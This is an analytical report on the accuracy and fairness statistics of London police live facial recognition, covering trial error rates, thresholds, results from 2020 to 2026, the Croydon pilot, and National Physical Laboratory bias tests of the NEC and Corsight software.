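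The 98% figure also counts alerts that nobody checked as errors. Yeung and Li report in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* that across all ten deployments, the Met engaged people after an alert 27 times and confirmed ten matches. The last six deployments accounted for 22 of those stops and eight of the correct matches, which leaves five stops and two correct matches for the first four. So about 60% of the early stops were mistaken, compared with 64% of the later ones, even though the false share of alerts had fallen from 98% to roughly 81%. Five stops is a very small sample, but officers seem to have been discarding most of the bad matches from the start.

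### Most of the errors were near the threshold

Fussey and Murray give the similarity score for every alert in Soho and Romford, which covers 37 of the 42 cases. The Met used a threshold of 0.55 because NEC recommended it, as South Wales Police had done at the football final.

Thirty of the 37 alerts scored 0.60 or less, and officers confirmed only two of those as correct. Of the seven that scored 0.61 or more, six were correct and officers rejected the other without checking it. A threshold of 0.61 would have given the Met seven alerts instead of 37, including six of the eight correct matches.

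A good threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, and this one is sensitive to small changes. A threshold of 0.60 would have produced nine alerts, including the same six confirmed as correct. But the alerts in Cardiff had also clustered just above 0.55. Much of the 81% probably reflects the threshold the Met chose, and a stricter one would have given a much better figure from the same software. The handheld devices at Romford, by contrast, had no threshold and showed street officers possible matches that scored below 0.55.

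### The Met's one in 1,000

The Met answered the 81% with an FPIR of about 0.1%, dividing, as Thompson explains, by all the faces the system processed.

The force did not explain its calculation at the time, as Techdirt complained in *London Metropolitan Police's Facial Recognition System Is Now Only Misidentifying People* (2019). Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate, illustrated the difference for Silicon UK with an imaginary event where the cameras scanned 1,000 people and matched 42. The 34 unconfirmed matches would be 3.4% of the people scanned. For a rate of 0.1%, the cameras would have had to scan about 34,000 faces.

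They probably scanned at least that many. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, take counts for two of the deployments from a report the Met published in 2020: about 10,000 faces at Stratford in June 2018 and 10,100 at Romford in February 2019. Fussey and Murray list five unconfirmed alerts on the first of those days and 13 on the second. Eighteen alerts in 20,100 faces is about one in 1,100, so the Met's figure holds up. (Negri and colleagues describe the 13 at Romford as "positive matches". They are almost certainly the false alerts, because the day's total was 16 and three were correct.)

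Yeung and Li give a much lower total, about 18,260 faces for all ten deployments, which would make the rate roughly one in 130. That total can't be right if two of the deployments alone account for 20,100 faces. If it is missing a zero, the rate for the whole programme is about one in 1,300.

The Met's answer was therefore accurate but not especially impressive, since the rate is about the worst that police guidance now recommends for most operations. Big Brother Watch objects to the force's use of the FPIR in general, because the measure does not take into account the number of true matches. If the software had missed all eight people it correctly matched, the Met could still have reported an error rate of one in 1,000.

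In *Sky News & others* (2019), Big Brother Watch accused the police of "attempting to spin stats". Met officer Duncan Ball said in a statement that the force was "extremely disappointed" with the Essex report, according to Black's *The Met's 'dangerous experimentation' with facial recognition technology is causing 'significant concerns'* (2019).

Fussey and Murray had earlier sent the Met a draft so that it could correct factual errors and respond to the findings, but it chose not to use its right of reply. They had also agreed the underlying counts with the team writing the Met's own evaluation. The two sides disagreed about what to divide by and what the results showed about the technology, but neither disputed how many alerts there had been or what happened after each one.

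### The force's own evaluation

The Met published its technical evaluation with the National Physical Laboratory in 2020. It could estimate the true positive identification rate (TPIR) because at each deployment it had loaded a second, "blue" watchlist containing pictures of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trial.

When the Met announced in January 2020 that it would start using the cameras operationally, it said they had identified 70% of wanted suspects and given false alerts in one in 1,000 cases, according to the BBC story *Met Police to deploy facial recognition cameras*, archived by News Sniffer. The 70% must come from the blue list, since nobody knew how many wanted suspects had walked past. It is better read as the TPIR for people who worked on the trials, and the rate for real suspects may well have been lower.

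The 70% and the Essex report's 81% don't conflict, although DIGIT contrasted the 70% with that report and wrote that the independent review had found the accuracy to be considerably lower. Suppose the cameras scanned 34,000 faces in the six observed deployments, and 11 or 12 of them belonged to people on the watchlist. With a TPIR of 70%, the system would correctly flag eight of those people and miss the other three or four. An FPIR of 0.1% would add 34 false alerts, so 81% of all alerts would be wrong.

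Negri and colleagues also had difficulty with the same evaluation. They propose a way of deciding whether a deployment is proportionate, in which lower reliability counts against deploying the cameras. They suggest measuring reliability with an F1 score, an average of TPIR and precision that is low if either is low. For London they enter 0.85, which they say comes from the Met's statistics. But a TPIR of 70% and a precision of 19% give an F1 score of about 0.30, and even the impossibly generous precision of 67% would give only 0.68.

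Yeung and Li make a more basic criticism of the Met's evaluation, distinguishing between testing whether the software recognises faces and testing whether it helps the police do something useful. The evaluation concluded that live face recognition would help the force stop dangerous people and make London safer, but Computer Weekly reports them as saying it offered no concrete evidence for this.

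Arrest totals are weak evidence for it too. Officers made eight arrests at the first Romford deployment, but only two followed alerts from the cameras. Three were of people who had seemed to avoid the cameras and turned out to have committed drug offences. Two were for shoplifting nearby. The last was of someone who had pulled down a hood to hide their face, after which an officer's handheld device found a match on the watchlist. The day ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests.

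The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, argued that the Met could have measured recognition and false alerts with volunteers in a simulated crowd. The force ran a volunteer-only trial in April 2019, after the ten deployments. Its evaluators told the Essex researchers that the results were hard to apply to real operations. That may be true of how officers respond to alerts and whether they can find people in a crowd, but it is a weaker reason to test the software itself on the public first.

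### Whether longer watchlists found more people

Some of the Met's planners argued that a longer watchlist would bring more matches, and several times used this to justify enlarging the lists. Fussey and Murray doubted this. They divided the size of each watchlist by the number of alerts and found one alert for every 5.5 watchlist images at the 2017 carnival, one for every 98 at the first Stratford deployment, and one for every 445 on the first day in Soho.

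This ratio leaves out the number of people who walked past, and the researchers acknowledge that crowd density and running time would distort it. The two deployments with published face counts allow a better comparison. The Romford watchlist was about four times as long as the Stratford one, and Romford had about 2.6 times as many unconfirmed alerts per face. The standard model would predict four times as many. The difference between 2.6 and four is not surprising, given that there were five alerts on one day and 13 on the other, and that Romford had better cameras.

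The planners' argument depends on correct matches, because extra false alerts are of little benefit. According to Yeung and Li, the Met's evaluation lists the growth of the watchlists, from about 250 people to over 2,000, as a key reason for the rise in arrests, and eight of the nine arrests came from the last few trials. Fussey and Murray's records do show eight arrests after alerts in Soho and Romford, but one was of the person the software had mistaken for somebody else.

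All eight correct matches in the observed deployments came after the watchlists had grown, which fits the planners' argument. But the Met had also moved to different parts of London, tightened its criteria for the watchlist and, for Romford, installed better cameras. Luck could also explain the pattern. If the eight correct matches had been scattered at random among the 42 alerts, the chance that none fell among the five at Stratford would have been about one in three.

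The headline percentages also rest on few cases. By a standard statistical calculation, eight correct matches out of 42 are compatible with a long-run rate of 10% to 33%, and 14 mistaken stops out of 22 with a rate of 43% to 80%. These ranges account only for chance, not for the doubt about the 20 unchecked alerts. They also assume that the system stayed the same, but the cameras, the watchlists and the officers' willingness to reject a match all changed between the first observed deployment and the last.

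## London since 2020: errors per face scanned

The Met moved from trials to routine use in February 2020. On 27 February its cameras scanned about 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus in central London and raised eight alerts, seven of them false. Big Brother Watch (2023) reported the result using both of the measures that the two sides had disagreed over in 2019. The false alerts were 0.081% of the faces scanned, or about one in 1,230, and 87.5% of the alerts.

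Both rates then fell steeply. By 2025 the Met was reporting about three false alerts for every million faces scanned, and by its own count more than 99% of its alerts were true.

### Big Brother Watch's objection

In 2023 the Met was quoting an FPIR of one in 6,000, or 0.017%, from a laboratory test. Big Brother Watch objected that such rates ignore true matches. It gave the example of an imaginary deployment that scanned 100,000 people and raised 17 alerts, all of them false, which would still have a rate of 0.017%.

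The example is sound, and it is a good reason not to call a low FPIR "accuracy". But the rate is still a legitimate measure, because scanning a bigger crowd does not lower it (false alerts rise in proportion) and a passer-by needs it to know the chance of a wrongful match. Precision can mislead too, since it would be zero in this example even with excellent software if no wanted person walked past.

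The group's headline figure, that 84.7% of matches were false, was out of date when it appeared. It covered every deployment since 2016, and 140 of the 150 false alerts in the group's table came from the trials before 2020. For January 2022 to May 2023, the same table lists 16 true alerts and three false ones, so 84% of the alerts in that period were true.

A later trial on the railways came close to the hypothetical. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is an FPIR of about 0.0002%, slightly lower than the Met's. The precision depends on the number of true alerts, and would be 0% with none and 90% with nine.

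The lack of arrests suggests that there were few true alerts, though it doesn't prove that there were none, since officers can identify someone correctly and have no reason to arrest them. About half of the Met's alerts in 2026 led to an arrest. If the railway watchlist was similar, there was only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that ten true alerts would produce no arrests. The Met's cameras also raised about one true alert for every 1,600 faces that year. At that rate, the railway police would have had around 300 true alerts.

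### The Met's figures since 2020

The Met used the cameras three times in 2020, not at all in 2021, six times in 2022, 23 times in 2023, 180 times in 2024 and 231 times in 2025. These counts come from *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a report by a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

The Metropolitan Police published its first annual report on live face recognition in October 2025, covering the year to September. The force's accompanying press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), reports more than three million faces scanned, ten people falsely matched and 962 arrests. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) adds the number of alerts, 2,077. For the calendar year 2025, the force's *Met wins judicial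 review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces.

The most detailed source is the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), which has a row for each deployment. Its 295 rows up to 16 October total about 4.65 million faces scanned, 2,878 alerts and 1,496 arrests. The table compares these periods with Oxford Circus and Big Brother Watch's counts for 2022 and 2023.

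| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False | FPIR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 27 February 2020 | 8,600 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 1,230 | 12.5% |
| January 2022 to May 2023 | Not stated | 19 | 3 | – | 84% |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | 99.5% |
| Calendar year 2025 | Over 3 million | At least 2,055 | 12 | 1 in 250,000 | 99.4% |
| January to 16 October 2026 | 4.65 million | 2,878 | 17 | 1 in 274,000 | 99.4% |

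(The 2,055 for 2025 is the number of people whom officers arrested or stopped without further action after an alert, as Garbett reports them.)

Precision therefore rose as the FPIR fell. The local news site South West Londoner reports the same change as a fall in the share of alerts that were false, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The last three rows are based on only 10, 12 and 17 errors, so the small differences between them are not meaningful.

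The error rates per face scanned and per alert are still far apart. In the year to September 2025, the Met's headline figure was 0.0003% of faces, while about 0.5% of alerts were false, a rate some 1,500 times as high. On a single day, the gap in percentage points can be greater. At Harlesden on 26 June 2026, one of six alerts was false, or 17%, but the Met recorded the "false alert rate" as 0.018%.

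National figures moved in the same direction. Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* gives 1,408 true and 28 false alerts for 2024 (98% precision), and 1,898 true and 13 false for 2025 (99.3%). The 2025 count must be incomplete, because the Met alone had more alerts.

The biggest change was at the Notting Hill Carnival, where 95 of the 96 alerts in 2017 were false but 96 of the 98 in 2025 were correct. Over the carnival weekend in 2026, the Met's cameras in the surrounding streets scanned about 293,000 faces and raised 221 alerts, one of which the force recorded as false. These results are not quite comparable, because the Met now puts its cameras on the routes to and from the carnival instead of inside it.

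### Why false alerts became rare

The Met went back to Oxford Circus four times in 2026. The cameras scanned about 152,000 faces there and raised 38 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false. At the 2020 rate, they would have raised about 124 false alerts. A change of location can't explain that improvement.

Precision could still have risen partly because more of the people walking past were on the watchlist. In 2020 the cameras at Oxford Circus raised one true alert in 8,600 faces, and in 2026 the London average was one in about 1,600. If that rate alone had changed, and false alerts had stayed at one in 1,230 faces, precision would have reached 43%. If the false alert rate (FPIR) alone had changed, precision would have reached 97%. These percentages are imprecise because the 2020 figure rests on a single true alert, but the fall in false alerts clearly accounts for most of the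 rise in precision.

That fall is more impressive than it looks, because the watchlist grew. It had 1,996 images at Romford in February 2019 and usually between 17,000 and 18,700 in 2026. Under the standard model, a list nine times as long should cause nine times as many false alerts. Dividing each FPIR by the length of the list gives one false match in about 1.5 million comparisons at Romford and one in about 5 billion in 2026.

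Some of this must come from the threshold. The Met set it at 0.55 during the trials. By 2024 the default was 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, and in every 2026 deployment it was 0.64. In Soho and Romford, even a threshold of 0.61 would have removed nearly all the alerts that officers did not confirm as correct.

The software has also changed. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face recognition for the Met and nationally, told Policing Insight that the algorithm had improved and that the force had become better at using it. At least one experienced operator attends each deployment to manage things like camera angles. Both claims are plausible, but the only way to separate the algorithm's effect from the threshold's is to run the old and new software on the same footage. A score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing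 from one version to the next.

Nobody knows how many more wanted people the higher threshold misses. The Met puts an officer working in the area on a "blue list" to check that the system is running properly, but its deployment record has no column for how often the cameras recognised that officer, or for any other estimate of the TPIR.

### Who is on the watchlist, and where the cameras go

The Met's watchlists include people wanted by the courts, people who have committed serious crimes, and people under court orders or special supervision, such as sex offenders. Many in the last group live openly and go shopping, so adding them to a watchlist raises the number of true alerts, and therefore precision, without any change in the software.

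Garbett argues that the Met keeps a large base watchlist and adds to it, instead of choosing people likely to be near each deployment. The 2026 record fits this. On 6 January the force used 16,843 images in Ilford, in east London, and 16,834 in Harrow, in the north-west. Garbett found that the lists grew at nearly every deployment in earlier years, but in 2026 they rose and fell, and were about 10% longer in October than in January.

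Listed people walk past the cameras much more often in some places than in others. On 27 July the cameras in Deptford raised seven alerts from 2,871 faces, or one in 410. On 6 August they raised one from 28,189 faces near Leicester Square, a tourist area. With an FPIR of one in 274,000, the expected precision would be 99.9% at the Deptford rate and 91% at the Leicester Square rate. With the FPIR of Oxford Circus in 2020, it would have been 75% and 4%. False alerts are now so rare that location affects precision much less than it used to.

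### How an alert comes to count as true

The Met records alerts in four classes. In the first ten months of 2026 it classed about 2,800 as confirmed true, 49 as unconfirmed true, 17 as confirmed false and none as unconfirmed false.

That last number is odd because officers in the London trials rejected 16 of 42 alerts on the pictures alone, and such rejections would seem to belong in the empty column. Officers may now record them as confirmed false. They evidently still reject some alerts, because in the year to September 2025 they did not stop four of the ten people the system falsely matched. The force counted every alert it recorded as unconfirmed in 2026 as true.

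Big Brother Watch raised this problem in 2023. Its observers had seen people trigger an alert and walk on without officers stopping them, and the Met sometimes recorded those matches as true without further checks.

A few rows of the 2026 record are also incomplete or inconsistent. In Bromley on 29 September, the system raised seven alerts and officers made four arrests, but every column for true and false alerts contains a zero. In Catford on 10 September, the force recorded 13 alerts but classified 13 as true and one as false. For Uxbridge on 1 October, the record gives a false alert rate of 0.00008%, but one false alert in 12,308 faces is 0.008%; apparently someone put a percent sign after the fraction without converting it. Across the whole record, 13 alerts have no classification.

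If all 49 unconfirmed alerts and all 13 unclassified ones were wrong, there would be 79 false alerts instead of 17. Precision would drop only to 97%, but the FPIR would rise to one in 59,000, nearly five times the rate that the Met's figures imply. The claim that most alerts are right is therefore much safer than the claim that only three or four faces in a million trigger a false alert.

People who think the system misidentified them have little paperwork to rely on. Garbett asked whether the Met could give people a record of being stopped after an alert, and the Mayor of London replied that police have no duty to make one. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that findings on five other forces by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, included gaps in record keeping and oversight.

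### Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black

Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report of October 2025 were of Black people. The Met called this "a very small sample size" and said that any imbalances were not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. In Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), Jasleen Chaggar, the group's legal and policy officer, called the 80% figure "disturbing".

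Ten cases is a small sample, but it can still give a significant result if it is lopsided enough. Suppose a quarter of the people who passed the cameras were Black, and each false alert was equally likely to fall on any passer-by. The chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black is then about one in 2,400. Black people would have to make up about half of everyone scanned for the result not to be significant at the usual 5% level. The Met may have used a different comparison.

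Nobody has counted the people scanned by ethnicity, and the same gap troubled the Court of Appeal in the South Wales case. Garbett shows that police deploy the cameras more often in less white areas. In 2025, 145 of the 231 deployments were in wards where the white share of the population was below the London average. That would raise the number of false alerts of Black people even if the software had the same false alert rate for every group. So would a watchlist with a large share of Black people, since lookalikes tend to come from the same group. But the crowd would have to be close to half Black for location alone to account for eight in ten.

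The risk to any one person was small in either case. If a quarter of the three million scans were of Black people, about one in 94,000 of those scans produced a false alert, compared with fewer than one in a million for everyone else, which is still a twelvefold difference. The 2026 record does not give the ethnicity of the 17 people it lists as false matches, so we can't tell from it whether the pattern continued.

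### Arrests and accuracy

The Met usually presents its false alert rate together with the number of arrests. In the year to September 2025, officers made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts, or 46%, and in 2026 the share was 52%. An alert that does not lead to an arrest is usually still correct. The system raised 14 alerts in Uxbridge on 27 April 2026 and 14 in Lewisham on 3 September, and the Met confirmed all of them as true. Officers made two arrests in Uxbridge and 11 in Lewisham. By the Met's count the software did equally well on both days, but the people it found were on the watchlist for different reasons.

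Garbett's figure of 925 people stopped in 2025 without further action also includes few misidentifications. The Met recorded only 12 false alerts that year, so nearly all of the 925 must have been people on the watchlist whom officers then had no grounds to arrest. Whether police should stop them is a fair question about the watchlist. Chaggar's complaint that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest is also about the watchlist, and is consistent with the 46%.

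Arrest totals also depend on how many people the cameras scan and who they are. In Westminster, where many passers-by are tourists, police made 147 arrests in 2025 from more than a million faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. That is about one arrest per 6,800 faces, compared with one per 2,700 across London. Chiswick says the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the technology. Outsiders can't check this, because the Met has refused to tell Garbett how many officers attend the deployments.

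The statement that nobody was arrested after a false alert is similarly limited. In February 2024 officers near London Bridge station held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with an anti-knife-crime group, for 30 minutes after a false match. South West Londoner reports that they demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. They released him without arrest, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include his case. Thompson took the Met to court and lost in 2026. The Met says that in the year covered by the annual report, officers wrongly stopped six people and spoke to each of them for less than five minutes.

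### The fixed cameras in Croydon

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tried fixed cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London, instead of its vans. It switched them on only during operations. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras in 24 operations, with 173 arrests and one false alert, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End*.

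The FPIR was therefore about one in 470,000. If each of the 173 arrests followed a separate true alert, there were at least 173 true alerts and one false one, so precision was at least 99.4%. The false alert appears to be the one the Met recorded for 9 January, among nine alerts that day.

UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports that the Met described the Croydon pilot's result as an arrest every 35 minutes. Across London in 2026, a typical deployment lasted about five hours and led to five arrests, or one an hour. Most of the difference came from the size of Croydon's crowd. The pilot produced one arrest per 2,700 people passing, the same as the London average for 2025, but about 4,600 people passed the cameras every hour.

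The Met also said that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. Without a similar area that had no cameras for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. Police Professional notes that 61% of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, and takes this as a sign that the cameras were tackling local crime and not just displacing offenders. But that figure only covers where the arrested people had offended, so it doesn't show whether other offenders moved elsewhere.

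## Laboratory tests in Britain: how "no significant bias" depends on the settings

Street results can't show how many wanted people the cameras miss, or whether false alerts are more likely for some groups than others, because nobody knows who walked past. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tried to measure both using volunteers. Police forces have cited its results as evidence that their software is fair.

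### How the laboratory ran its tests

In July and August 2022 the laboratory sent 401 volunteers through the crowds at five police deployments: three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Most of the volunteers came from agencies that supply film extras, and the rest were police cadets. They walked past the cameras 3,988 times, among about 132,000 members of the public. The police saved the video, so the laboratory could later run different companies' software on it.

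In each test, the laboratory runs the video twice. To measure the true positive identification rate (TPIR), it adds the volunteers' photographs to about 180,000 custody images from the Met and counts the walks that produce the right match. To measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR), it removes the volunteers' photographs, so any match for a volunteer is false. Mansfield (2023), in the report on the first test, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, says that staff checked for volunteers who already had a custody picture and removed four people from the custody images. Staff ignored all alerts for the public because they could not tell which were correct.

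The custody images include about 30,000 from each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. No real watchlist in 2022 was nearly as long, but the laboratory needed a long list to produce enough errors to study. With a list of 1,800 images, the software it tested in 2026 would probably have raised no false alerts in 3,988 walks, leaving none to compare between groups.

The tests follow ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, which covers how to measure and report error rates but does not set a pass mark. The laboratory wrote its own criteria for whether software is "equitable", meaning it treats groups about equally. Software passes if the groups' error rates do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference is too small to affect people in practice. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if chance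 alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

### "1 in 6,000" and "does not discriminate"

The first test covered NeoFace V4, the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police were using. Its TPIR was 89% at a threshold of 0.6, and it raised 12 false alerts in about 4,000 walks with a watchlist of 178,000 images, an FPIR of 0.30%. Mansfield divided that FPIR by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 images, which gave 0.017%, or 1 in 6,000. The estimate for 1,000 images was 1 in 60,000.

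The 89% came from a second run, after staff loosened the settings that decide which faces in the video are good enough to compare. In London, with the original settings, the TPIR was 85% and the FPIR was 0.25%, slightly lower than in the second run.

After the Met's announcement, Acklam (2023), in *Met Police study into facial recognition technology has promising results*, told readers in west London that the chance of a false match was one in 6,000 for each person walking past the camera. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* also gave the threshold and the length of the watchlist, without which the number means little. A watchlist of 10,000 images was realistic at the time. Lindsey Chiswick told MPs that the Met's lists usually held 8,000 or 9,000 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

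The Met's lists have since grown to about 18,000 images. At a threshold of 0.6, the same test implies a false alert rate of about 1 in 3,300 for lists of that size. But the force has also raised its threshold to 0.64, where the test produced no false alerts. With the original detection settings, the TPIR fell from 85% at 0.6 to 79% at 0.64. The Met publishes no estimate of the TPIR, so the laboratory's is the best available, although it is based on tests with volunteers and the software may have changed since.

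The results on bias depended even more on the threshold. The table shows how many volunteers the software falsely matched at least once with the original detection settings.

| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| Share of walks | 26% | 29% | 45% |

At a face-match threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the people falsely matched were Black, and the difference between groups was clearly significant. At 0.6 and above, Mansfield found no significant difference and judged the software equitable.

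That judgement rests on very few people. In the second run at 0.6, the software falsely matched seven volunteers, none of them White, although White people made 45% of the walks. If false matches fell on volunteers at random, the chance that none would be White is about 1.5%. This suggests that the difference at 0.56 had not disappeared at 0.6, but the calculation isn't a proper test, because anyone can find an odd pattern after seeing the results.

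Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales, nevertheless said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology "does not discriminate on the grounds of gender, age or race". But the study found a significant difference by age. The software recognised 84% of passes by people under 21 and 93% of those by people over 42. Mansfield thought this was partly because most of the young volunteers came on the busiest day, when taller people in the crowd hid shorter ones from the cameras. On that day the TPIR was 77% for people under 170 cm and 91% for taller people. A lower TPIR also makes young suspects less likely to be caught, which most people would not call discrimination against them.

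The true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 5.1% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the 5% cut-off and appeared in the summary as "not statistically significant". It could have been significant if a handful of walks past the camera had turned out differently.

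Campaigners read too much into the same report. Big Brother Watch (2023) said it confirmed that the technology "does have significant race and sex biases", which police could reduce through their settings. The claim about race was right at low thresholds. But the software falsely matched almost equal numbers of women and men at every threshold (16 and 17 at 0.56), and the difference in their TPIR was not significant.

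The police summary, Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, is more careful about live cameras. It says only that some settings have "no statistical significance between demographic performance". It then says that performance in retrospective searches did not vary at all between groups. The laboratory had tested only whether those searches put the right person at the top of the list, which they did every time. It had not set a threshold, so every search for someone not in the database would have returned a list of wrong people. When Mansfield looked at the highest-scoring wrong matches in those searches, most again involved Black volunteers.

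In May 2023, Mansfield told a committee of MPs that "you could never show that there is no bias," because any test will show some difference by chance. There was some evidence of bias against Black people at low thresholds, but Mansfield believed that the Met was not using such settings.

At a workshop the Met held with the Alan Turing Institute that October, some participants also questioned the study's statistical significance and the choice of 0.6 as the threshold. *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, 2023) records the reply that a human officer would always assess a match. That may protect some people from a wrongful stop, but it doesn't answer the question about the software, and the laboratory did not test officers.

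### The Corsight test of March 2026

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory reported a test on the same video of Corsight's Apollo 4, the software used by Essex Police. Corsight's scores are not comparable with NEC's. All the rates in the table are for the full list of 180,000 images.

| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts | People falsely matched | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, White people |
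|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1.20% | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 0.52% | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 0.17% | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 0.05% | 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The headline rates use a threshold of 55, which some forces have used on the street. The test produced seven false alerts in 3,988 walks, or about 1 in 570. The other rates are that figure divided by ten for a list of 18,000 images (1 in 5,700) and by 100 for a list of 1,800 (1 in 57,000). A test of 3,988 walks is too small to directly measure a rate as low as 1 in 57,000.

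Corsight's rate of 1 in 5,700 is close to NEC's 1 in 6,000, but NEC's figure is for a shorter list. At 18,000 images NEC's rate would be 1 in 3,300, so Corsight did better in this test at about the same TPIR. Corsight had seven false alerts and NEC had 12, a difference that a few unusual faces could explain.

NEC's software recognised Black women least often. Corsight's, at a threshold of 55, recognised White men least often (86%) and Black men most often (94%), although the differences between groups were not significant. The day of the walk had a bigger effect, with a TPIR of 84% on one Oxford Street day and 93% at Piccadilly Circus. More of the Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day than on the other days, which probably raised their recognition rates.

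False matches followed the same pattern for both products, with Black volunteers affected most. Both tests used the same volunteers, so this is weaker evidence than two separate studies would be. If one volunteer has a face that software easily confuses with others, that person can affect every test. Mansfield had noticed such a volunteer, whose pictures scored above 0.6 against five strangers, and could not find the reason.

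### Why the same results can be "equitable" and "not equitable"

At a threshold of 50, the differences in Corsight's FPIR were statistically significant. The laboratory used the College of Policing's guideline of 1 in 1,000 to judge whether the differences were large enough to affect people in practice, and applied this limit to Black women, the group with the highest rate.

With 180,000 images their FPIR was 2.67%. For a list of 18,000 the laboratory divided this by ten, which gave 0.267%, or 1 in 375. This was above the limit, so the laboratory judged the software not equitable. For a list of 1,800 the estimate was 0.027%, or 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at the same threshold.

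The software was just as uneven with both lists. Making the list ten times shorter cuts everyone's risk of a false flag tenfold, so the ratio between a Black woman's risk and a White woman's stays the same, although fewer people are affected. If 10,000 Black women walked past, the software would falsely flag about 27 with the longer list and about three with the shorter one. It is reasonable to care about that number, but "equitable" is a confusing word for it, because most readers would take it to mean that the risks were equal.

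The guideline was also a loose standard, because one group's rate can be many times higher than everyone else's and still pass.

The 2026 report's estimates for real watchlists also assume that those watchlists are as evenly mixed as the test list, because the report only divides by ten or 100. One in six images on the test list showed a Black woman. Real watchlists contain far fewer likely lookalikes for Black women, so the true rate for them would probably be lower than 1 in 375. The 2023 report adjusted for this by using a list of 10,000 with the same mix of people as the Met's arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, NEC's estimated FPIR was then about 1 in 1,000 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and 1 in 5,800 for White men.

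*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, the police summary of the test by Science & Technology in Policing, says that the laboratory considered equitability at thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. It reports that the differences were not significant at 63 and 55 but doesn't give the result for 50. A force would need that result most when considering a lower threshold, such as the 51 that the Police Chief Scientific Adviser considered for Essex.

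### What seven false alerts can show

At a threshold of 55, three volunteers (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman) set off all seven false alerts. The averages and error margins in the report imply that the woman set off five of them, on about ten walks. For a list of 18,000 images, the FPIR would have been about 1 in 20,000 without her and about 1 in 3,300 with one more volunteer like her. The headline figure of 1 in 5,700 therefore depends heavily on how many people like her the laboratory happened to recruit.

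The National Physical Laboratory says there were too few false alerts at this threshold to reveal differences between groups. It still classes the software as equitable there because, under its criteria, a difference that isn't significant counts as a pass.

But with only three people to compare, the test could hardly have found a significant difference. About 28% of the volunteers were Black. If false matches fell on volunteers at random, the chance that all three people would be Black is about 2%, so that result would have been significant in a simple comparison with everyone else. The chance of two or more is about 19%, so two out of three would not have been significant. Even if the software was several times as likely to misidentify Black people, the most likely result was therefore still "not significant".

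A larger test could settle the question. The laboratory had 111 Black volunteers and 168 White ones. If 1.8% of Black people (the rate in the test) and 0.3% of White people were liable to be falsely matched at this threshold, the standard sample-size formula shows that it would need roughly 700 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The criteria also have the perverse effect of making a smaller test easier to pass. With 40 volunteers there might have been no false alerts, and the software would then have counted as equitable at every threshold. The result also doesn't depend on whether the false alert rate meets the guideline. At a threshold of 55, the observed rate for Black women was 1 in 1,200 for a list of 18,000, which is just inside the guideline. With all 180,000 images it was 0.83%, or 1 in 120, which is far outside, but the software would still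 pass because the difference between groups was not significant.

The laboratory could instead have asked how large a difference between groups its results rule out. The results are too imprecise to rule out much. Three of the 401 people were falsely matched at this setting, so the share of the population whom the software would falsely match could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.2%, and the range for any single ethnic group is wider.

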